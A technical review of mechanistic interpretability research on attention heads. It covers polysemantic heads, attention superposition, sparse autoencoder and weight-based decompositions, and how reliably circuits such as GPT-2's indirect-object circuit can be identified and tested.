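Asking whether a signal sits in a few heads or many assumes that heads are the natural parts of attention. The architecture divides each attention layer into heads, but the functions a model learns need not match that division. One head can do several unrelated jobs, which makes it polysemantic. Several heads can also do one job together without any single head showing it, which researchers call attention superposition. Both would distort a count of heads. A polysemantic head may be shortlisted for one job even though most of the damage from removing it comes from losing a different job. A job shared by twenty heads looks distributed even if it is a single operation.

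### Several jobs in one head

Neurons in MLP layers can be polysemantic too, but each one can write along only one direction. A neuron adds a · w to the residual stream, where a is how strongly it fires and w is a fixed vector. If it fires for both Korean text and academic citations, it writes along the same direction for both, so later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. Researchers call this overlap superposition, and it lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. A head writes O V xⱼ, which can point in as many independent directions as the head has dimensions (128 in Llama 3.1 8B). It could write (1, 0) for one job and (0, 1) for another, and later layers could tell the two apart using this head's output alone. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

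The contrast with neurons has exceptions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that fired for three unrelated kinds of text. No other neuron distinguished the three, but the model could still tell them apart using the rest of the residual stream.

HeadVis (2026) introduces a tool of the same name that shows what a head attends to across a broad sample of text. Luger and colleagues used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One head they examined was already known to measure the width of the current line by attending from one newline to an earlier one. On ordinary text, it also attended between the two tokens of a year (from "776" to "1" in 1776) and between the parts of a long word (from "ability" to "interpret"). These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples.

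To check whether the behaviours also differ inside the head, the team applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters only as a hint. A direct test would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check that together they reproduce the original head, but nobody has yet done this for this head. When the team tested the simple behaviour with years by trying different years in a fixed prompt, the head unexpectedly attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

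Earlier work had linked one head to multiple-choice questions, where it copies the label of the correct answer, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text by matching "about to mention this" at the current position with "this is the relevant content" at an earlier one. It does this in sentiment classification and dialogue as well as in exams. The features differ from case to case and are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

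Luger and colleagues guess that this head has a single, general function. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and have no description of that function precise enough to test on the rest.

Another head in Haiku uses factual information to find the city that doesn't belong in a list. The team wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city. Its query for a country points away from its keys for that country's own cities (an average cosine of −0.47) and is unrelated to its keys for other cities (+0.01). A probe that read these attention scores could therefore tell which cities belong to a country, even though the head attends most to the one that doesn't.

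That head also depends on an earlier one. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which has no obvious connection with either country. The earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who looked only at the tokens, or only at the later head, would not have found the reason.

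Estimates of how many heads are polysemantic depend on the method. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small are. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and then read the ten features most closely tied to each head. Their count could include heads like the one for multiple-choice questions, which may do only one job even though its examples activate different features.

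These results suggest checking a shortlisted head on ordinary text before naming it after a task. That has become easier since June 2026, when *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of HeadVis that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### One job in several heads

Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention operations are spread across several heads, but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are studied together. No confirmed example seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Most of what researchers know about attention superposition comes from toy models.

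Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the best-known example of a computation spread across heads, in work by Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan. They trained one-layer transformers on rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". One head can't implement both rules by attending to the 0, because its output depends on the token it attends to, which is 0 in both cases, while the right answer depends on the current token. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

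Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can follow a large number of these rules without error. Head A always reads the current token and raises the matching answer. If there is a 0, head B reads it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head B reads the current token and cancels head A. The table shows the effect on the score of "4" if head A adds 3.

| Text | Head A | Head B | Total |
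|---|---|---|---|
| 0 earlier, now 1 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| No 0 earlier, now 1 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Trained models divided the work less cleanly, with each head handling some of the rules. But two heads are enough for the task, so the models didn't have to squeeze many operations into too few heads, and the team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description. The example still shows how knockouts can mislead. On texts that contain a 0, removing head B changes nothing, so head A appears to do the whole job, even though it never checks whether there was a 0.

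*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another task, in which the answer depends on two earlier tokens. In a model with two heads, each head attends to one of the tokens and makes several possible answers more likely, but only the right answer is boosted by both heads. This resembles the additive recall of facts, and Chughtai and colleagues have suggested factual recall as a good place to look for attention superposition. But a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve this task, so again the computation did not need to be split between heads. A commenter on the post drew a more general lesson from Anthropic's correction, that a computation can look spread across several heads only because the researcher hasn't understood the algorithm.

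In a third toy model, from January 2024, Anthropic did force attention operations to share heads. It trained the model to represent five made-up operations with only two heads. The operations overlapped in a regular geometric pattern, as features in superposition do, but usually only if each operation read from and wrote to few dimensions. The heads in this model were weighted mixtures of ready-made attention patterns, whereas a real head computes its own pattern from queries and keys.

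*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) found that heads can share tasks in small attention models that compute their own attention patterns and learn several regression tasks at once. When a model had two heads per task, each task got its own pair, but when it had three heads for two tasks, all three contributed to both. These results make it plausible that heads share tasks when there are too few of them, but they don't show that large language models have too few heads.

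### When training produces specialised heads

If several heads in a trained model look alike, they could each be doing part of the same task, or they could be duplicates that never specialised. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically how heads specialise in a simple case. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal. The signal is a mixture of several hidden directions, and the mixture varies between inputs. A single layer of heads learns to pick out the vector containing the signal, and the layer's output is the average over all heads.

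Training has two phases. In the first, all heads move together towards the average direction of the signal, as long as that average isn't zero. In the second, they diverge and align with the directions that vary between inputs. If the signal always pointed the same way, there would be no such directions to divide among the heads. In a simulation with vectors of 10,000 entries and two heads, the heads began to learn the average direction after about one unit of training time and began to diverge after about ten. For vectors with D entries, the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to D for the first phase and to D log D for the second.

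Redundant heads do harm in this setting. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still adds a mixture of vectors to the output, and that mixture is mostly noise. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax attention is generally not the best choice here, and propose a version that lets such heads contribute nothing. The noise may be another reason why removing heads sometimes improves performance. However, the heads they study copy the vectors they attend to unchanged and use queries that don't depend on the input. A head in a language model can do less harm, for instance by attending to a token from which it copies almost nothing.

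### Other ways to divide an attention layer

Sparse autoencoders divide the combined output of a layer rather than treating each head separately. Kissane and colleagues stacked the mixtures of values from all heads in a layer into one vector z, which has 12 × 64 = 768 entries in GPT-2 small, and approximated it as

z ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features at any one token. Since z is a stack, each direction dᵢ divides into one slice per head, and the length of a slice shows how much that head contributes. If the slices for three heads have lengths 3, 1 and 0, those heads contribute 75%, 25% and 0%. A feature with many long slices is spread across many heads, though this description treats it as one unit.

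On average, 3 to 21 features were active at each token, depending on the layer. Zeroing a layer's output makes the model's predictions worse, and using the reconstruction instead avoided 76% to 99% of that decline. The method does not explain why the heads attend where they do.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to test for attention superposition in an 18-layer transformer. Their multi-token transcoders move features between positions, and each feature can use its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, it usually took two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found that an autoencoder trained on two layers at once needed about half as many active features as two separate ones, so some signals may be spread across layers as well as heads.

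Jermyn and colleagues call the single-head result a moderate update in favour of attention superposition. Some gap was expected, because features that can use any combination of heads can also use just one, so the evidence is the size of the gap. This evidence is statistical and doesn't identify a particular behaviour that several heads perform together. Luger and colleagues were still looking for an example of that kind about a year later.

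*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer in Llama 3.1 8B with a trained substitute that has about 32,000 small heads instead of 32. Each small head writes along a single direction, and only 128 are active at each token. The paper does the same for Pythia 160M, where one small head that predicts a repeated "you" was split almost equally between two of the original heads. About 25% of the small heads corresponded to several original heads.

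Their arithmetic example shows how several units can jointly carry one piece of information from the prompt. Given "36+62=", three small heads in the Llama substitute read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. If an ordinary head contained all three units, knocking it out would remove them together, which would look like losing a single signal.

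Luger and colleagues point out a drawback of all these methods. Each unit writes along only one direction, so a general operation such as copying a repeated word is split across many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next because it did before". A signal can therefore look more distributed in the new units than in heads.

### One behaviour traced across heads

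The most direct evidence that an attention behaviour crosses heads comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the company Goodfire and their collaborators. They divided the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, instead of its activations. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ꜀ u꜀ v꜀ᵀ

where v꜀ determines what a piece reads and u꜀ what it writes. Training favours pieces of which only a few matter for any given input, while the rest can be removed in any combination. A piece of a query or key matrix can extend over every head in the layer.

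In the second layer, head L1H1 attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. In several heads, the same query piece and key piece interact strongly at short distances. Removing the query piece, or subtracting only its interaction with the key piece, sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads still seem to read largely different information from the tokens they attend to, so they are not simply copies of one another.

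L1H1 also does more than attend to the previous token, which receives only about 60% of its attention. The same query piece interacts with another key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to such boundaries in most heads, at different distances. Zeroing L1H1 would therefore remove part of both behaviours and leave the rest of each in other heads, so the resulting damage would not be a measure of either behaviour.

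This is probably not the missing example of attention superposition. The Goodfire paper doesn't describe it that way and uses the term only for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads they use. L1H1 is also easy to interpret by itself, so the case wouldn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard.

The pieces may also not be the model's real parts. The two pieces behind the previous-token behaviour matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Training rewards using few pieces, so it might merge similar operations that different heads always perform together. The decomposition also failed a severe test in which an optimiser searched for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. The model's predictions changed moderately after 20 steps of search and beyond recognition after 160. The paper argues that complete robustness to such a search might not be desirable.

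Goodfire's method found a unit that spans multiple heads, but *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used another method and found a smaller unit inside a single head. It examined heads involved in completing sentences about Mary and John. In a head that detects repeated names, it found a component that responds mainly to "John", and removing that component suppressed the head's attention to the earlier "John". It found no corresponding component for "Mary".

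### Counting units instead of heads

A signal that many heads carry can be compact in other units, but compactness is easy to achieve if one chooses the unit after seeing the signal. If u is the unembedding direction for "yes" minus "no", direct logit attribution gives the contribution of a layer's heads to the answer preference δ, leaving out the final normalisation, as

Σₕ u · outputʰ = u · (Σₕ outputʰ)

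The right-hand side involves a single direction whether one head contributes or all 32 do. Finding one direction that accounts for δ is therefore not evidence of how the model computes it.

A fairer test would use units learned from ordinary text, without reference to δ, and measure how few of them account for most of the effect, compared with equally active units picked at random. Sparse autoencoders, small replacement heads and weight pieces all provide units learned this way, but so far researchers have used them mainly to study copying, syntax and arithmetic. Of the examples He and colleagues list, the closest to a stored fact is a small head in Pythia 160M, which an automatic method labelled as relating to Apple and products such as the iPhone. Removing that small head, and separately the original heads it draws on, would show whether a fact about the iPhone depends on the small head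 itself or on something else in the original heads.

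## What localized and distributed results imply for circuits

After choosing a unit, whether the head or something smaller, researchers often claim that certain units form a circuit. This is stronger than saying that a behaviour depends on those units. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges connect one component's output to another's input. A circuit C is a part of this graph that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. To run C by itself, researchers knock out everything outside it.

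Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for a circuit when they studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Let F(C) be the average margin of "Mary" over "John" when only C runs normally, and let M be the whole model. The first criterion is faithfulness, which means that the circuit alone behaves like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| is small

Completeness means that nothing relevant lies outside the circuit. If so, removing the same heads K from the model and from the circuit should have the same effect. For every set K inside C,

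|F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small

Minimality means that no part is idle. For every component v in C, there must be some set K, also inside C but not containing v, for which

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large

The set K lets a backup head count as a working part, because its removal makes a difference once the main heads are gone.

### How the indirect-object circuit scored

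Researchers call this the indirect-object circuit because "Mary" is the indirect object of the sentence. GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56, and the circuit's margin differed by 0.46, or 13%, so papers often quote a faithfulness of 87%.

The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues count pairs of heads and token positions, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the total. They also left every MLP running. The model could still do the task when almost any single MLP was removed, but not when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed together. So the 87% describes what the 26 heads can do with the help of the model's MLPs.

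The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads only barely met the threshold, which required each head to change the margin by at least 1% of its normal value for some choice of K. It did worse on completeness. The gaps were small when K was random or contained only one type of head, but a greedy search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full margin. The intact circuit therefore behaves like the intact model, but removing the same heads from both can make them behave very differently. The sets that caused this mixed several types of head, and Wang and colleagues had no explanation for them.

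A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it looks at least as good as the full circuit. But removing random heads or whole types of heads showed that it was incomplete.

### What each pattern allows

The table applies these criteria to three toy models, each with a margin of 4. In the first, ten heads supply 0.4 each, but only if a "gate" head is working. In the second, either head A or head B can supply the whole margin alone. In the third, A and B supply it only together.

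| Model | Proposed circuit | Loss from removing it | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and ten heads | Gate only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B redundant | A only | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B redundant | A and B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B jointly required | A only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B jointly required | A and B | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the gate destroys the behaviour, but the gate alone doesn't produce it. A knockout can therefore find a few necessary heads without finding a circuit, as happened with the five-head sets of Bair and colleagues. In this toy model, researchers would correctly find the behaviour localized if they used knockouts to test which heads are necessary, and distributed if they kept only the top heads to test whether those are sufficient.

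Some researchers use "circuit" in a weaker sense. Xu calls a group of heads a circuit if removing it harms the relevant behaviour more than removing random heads does. One example is a group of five first-layer heads in OLMo 1B. Removing them raised the loss on artificial sequences by 1.85, slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer did (1.78). Xu takes this as evidence that the five account for essentially all of the layer's contribution. But the intact model predicted only 1% of these tokens correctly, so a circuit had hardly any successful behaviour to reproduce.

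When components are redundant, several circuits can be equally faithful. In the second toy model, A alone and B alone are both perfectly faithful, and nothing in the intact model's behaviour favours one over the other. The completeness criterion requires the circuit to include both. The pair also passes the minimality test, because A matters once B is removed.

When two heads are both required, they clearly form a circuit, but their roles are hard to state separately because removing either one eliminates the whole margin. The indirect-object circuit contains a chain of this kind. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before and output the position of its first appearance. Other heads use this position to stop the name movers from attending there. The first group's output favors "Mary" only through its effect on the second group. The first group includes induction heads, which here mainly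 point to a position instead of copying the next token.

Additive signals raise a different difficulty, since the circuit exists but has no natural cutoff for which heads to include. Suppose 50 heads contribute to a margin, and each contributes 5% less than the one before. The largest contribution is 5.4% of the total and the smallest is 0.4%. The table shows how many heads a circuit needs to reach a given share of the total. For comparison, it also shows a steeper decline, in which each head contributes half as much as the one before.

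| Share required | Heads needed, steep decline | Heads needed, slow decline | Last head included | First head left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 13 | 2.93% | 2.78% |
| 80% | 3 | 27 | 1.43% | 1.36% |
| 90% | 4 | 35 | 0.95% | 0.90% |
| 95% | 5 | 41 | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| 99% | 7 | 48 | 0.49% | 0.46% |

The last two columns are for the slow decline. Wherever the researcher stops, the last head inside the circuit and the first one outside contribute almost equally. Including only heads that contribute at least 1% would give 33 heads and 88% of the margin, but a threshold of 0.5% would be just as defensible. With the steep decline, the choice of threshold hardly matters. Publishing the whole curve is therefore more informative than publishing a list of heads with a faithfulness score.

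A slow decline also makes the list of heads unstable. Neighbouring heads differ by only 5%, so a 10% error in measuring each contribution would reorder the heads near the cut-off every time someone repeated the experiment. Two teams could report noticeably different circuits for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

### Faithfulness depends on the test

The 87% score depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had removed whole nodes outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues cut the edges outside it instead, the scores rose substantially. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with edges cut at specific token positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave "Mary"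 a larger advantage than the full model did.

Replacing outputs with those from another sentence tended to give lower scores than replacing them with averages. Knocking out components at every token position also tended to give lower scores than knocking them out only at positions outside the circuit. Averaging over more sentences raised the score. The circuit scored higher on sentences where the repeated name comes first than on those where it comes second.

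A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore include prompts where the circuit's margin is far too small and others where it is far too large.

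Miller and colleagues argue that the method used to knock out parts of a model partly defines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that another team compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. The transformer calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems to lie outside the circuit, but setting the signal to zero destroys the position information, so the edge seems to belong.

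Earlier work tested three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but they were judged against the circuit required when activations are set to zero, so they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the test to match the search, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A high score also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

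1. **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt.
2. **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
3. **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added.

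Two circuits built into compiled transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit in GPT-2 small for choosing a year later than a given one failed all three.

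These tests are very demanding. A circuit that reproduced 87% of the model's margin on every prompt would always prefer the right name, yet it would fail the equivalence test because the model would score higher each time. The minimality result need not contradict Wang and colleagues, because they tested heads and Shi and colleagues tested edges. Shi and colleagues also removed edges from an otherwise intact circuit, which makes backup connections look unnecessary. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

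In an easier comparison, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is only modest evidence in their favor, because a random circuit of that size probably lacks some edges that the task needs. Removing the indirect-object circuit also did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of equal size. But replacing the signals in the whole model with those from another prompt did less damage than replacing them only in the circuit, so Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality. They consider the circuits found so far short of the ideal but far from random.

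### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Several different circuits can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers without error. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

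As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not resolve the problem, and Méloux and colleagues ask why an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one because it has one extra node.

The figure of 85 probably overstates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that gave the right answers, without requiring completeness or minimality, so some of the 85 may be copies of others with idle parts added. The networks were also not transformers. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model learns far more tasks than that, which might reduce the number further, but it is also far larger, which tends to increase it. In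 a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports evidence of a related problem in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object and year tasks, the importance of components varies from input to input, even when calculated exactly. A circuit search averages importance over a limited sample and then applies a cut-off, so a different sample can produce a different circuit. The paper's measure of stability treats all edges alike, which leaves open whether the circuits share a stable core and differ only at the margins, as they would if importance declined gradually across components.

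The wording of prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 using several kinds of sentence, such as those with two people, three people or a passive verb. It then tested each circuit on the other kinds. The faithfulness scores depended on both the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it, although every circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

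### When the order of evidence changes the heads

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found a case in which the number of selected heads ranges from one to 12. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, prompts containing 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. The model then had to choose between "various" and "successful". Neither word was correct, so the choice measures an answer preference with no factual signal.

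Let Δ be the change in that preference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. To choose heads, Li and colleagues combined two scores. The first measures how much of the effect disappears when they set the heads' outputs at the last position to zero:

removal = 1 − |Δ after zeroing| / |Δ|

For the second, they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other number of Bs, and measured the resulting change in preference:

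recovery = 1 − |Δ − change from replacement| / |Δ|

They averaged recovery over both directions, from few Bs to many and from many to few. The search could select at most 12 heads.

| Order of the symbols | Δ | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
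| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 |

Random heads from the same layers removed at most 7% of the effect on average, so the selected heads matter more than random ones in all four cases. However, the preference seems localized in one head for the first order and more spread out for the second.

This contrast is partly due to the size of the effects. With all Bs first, the effect was small, and one head accounted for most of it. With all Cs first, 12 heads removed about 1.29 units and left 0.68, which is nearly three times the entire effect in the first row. The second search also stopped at its limit of 12 heads, so the true number could be higher.

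The heads chosen for one order did not always work for another. Li and colleagues compared sets of eight heads so that size could not explain the difference. Recovery on other orders ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where a negative value means the replacement made the mismatch worse. The choice of answer words mattered too. The set selected for "various" and "successful" removed 38% of the effect on a choice between "cat" and "dog", while a newly selected set removed 64%.

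Some of the heads have a wider role. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only symbols and the answers "yes" and "no", then asked the model which of two states more reports supported, for example whether an item was open or closed. Zeroing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports themselves. This experiment can't show whether the heads weigh evidence or merely help to write "yes" and "no". Li and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a circuit, because the rest of the model kept running during every test.

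### One gating head in one model

The second case compares models instead of prompts. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten vision-language models which quarter of an image contains a given object. They shifted the residual stream at the object's name in a direction associated with a different quarter, for example bottom right instead of top left. They then compared how often this shift and a random shift of the same size made the model switch to the new answer.

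When the prompt asked only for an answer, the change worked in all ten models. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the effect on the next token nearly vanished in eight of them. Wang and Xu describe this as a gate on the route from the object's name to the answer, and they looked for heads that close it. If a head closes the gate, removing that head should restore the effect.

In InternVL3-8B, removing head 21 in layer 27 increased the effect by 0.063, or about six more switches per hundred attempts. Removing any one of the layer's other 31 heads changed it by at most 0.02. Removing head 21 made almost no difference (0.007) when the prompt asked only for an answer. In LLaVA-OV-7B, the best head found restored only 0.013, within the range of the ineffective heads in InternVL3-8B.

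The evidence that the gate is distributed in LLaVA is weak. Wang and Xu removed heads one at a time, which would miss redundant heads, and the effective heads could also lie in a layer they did not scan. The localized result in InternVL3-8B is only partial. In the sample used for the scan, the patch already had an effect of 0.095 with step-by-step prompts, although the main experiment had found none. Wang and Xu call their scan a proof of concept.

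Whether the gate appears closed also depends on the measure. In InternVL3-8B, the patch still raised the target answer's logit by 0.421 under the step-by-step prompt, but not enough to make it the top answer. The gate therefore appears closed if we look only at the chosen answer, but the logits show that a weakened signal still gets through.

### Real parts or useful approximations

One view is that circuits are real parts of a model, which researchers can describe more or less accurately. The indirect-object circuit supports this view because it can be used to predict a failure. In this circuit, the model finds the right name by excluding the repeated one, so repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then favored the wrong name, "John", in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When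 the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. But an arbitrary set of 26 heads with the same faithfulness score would not have given researchers a reason to try them.

The other view treats a circuit as an approximation that depends on the chosen task, metric and tolerance. Its supporters can accept that 26 heads explain the names task well without believing that exactly those 26 heads form a separate object in the model. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic version that accepts several incompatible explanations as long as they help people predict or control the model. As an example, they cite the dispute over dormant pathways, in which Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024 that their own method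 still met the goals of prediction and control.

Miller and colleagues' finding that results depend on the method doesn't refute the first view. Zeroing a signal answers a different question from replacing it with another prompt's signal, and in the compiled transformer each question had one correct answer. Méloux and colleagues' toy networks are a more serious problem for that view, because many answers remained even after the question was fixed. Requiring completeness may rule out some of those answers, but even the best-studied circuit in a language model failed the hardest completeness test.

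If a circuit is a real part of the model, most of its members should reappear when researchers vary the prompts, the replacement values and the sample, whereas if it's mainly a product of the method, its membership should change with each of these choices. In the random-order prompts of Li and colleagues, any two of three documented searches shared at least five ninths of their combined heads, which suggests a stable core of heads plus others that vary between searches. When heads add to a signal and their contributions decline slowly in size, the circuit seems better described as a product of the method, even if every contribution is real, because nothing in the model marks where the circuit ends.

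### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often check a claimed location by editing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary for the change or was the best place to make it. It also doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence of localization is stronger. As Bair and colleagues summarise the result, editing the weights that localization identifies is not always the most effective way to change a model's behaviour.

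Editing a component can change a model's answer even when knocking it out would have no effect, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose component A adds 4 to the margin of "Italy" over "Spain", while component B contributes nothing, so knocking B out has no effect. An editor who wants the model to answer "Spain" can change A so that it adds −4, or leave A alone and make B add −8. Either edit brings the total to −4. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the component contributed to the original answer, which is what a knockout tests.

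Someone who wants to remove the original signal in this example, rather than rewrite the fact, needs to find A, because deleting B achieves nothing. Bair and colleagues accordingly see their task-specific heads as possible targets for removing a capability, though they accept the results of Hase and colleagues on editing. Redundancy also limits this approach, since a second component may still supply "Italy" after A is deleted.
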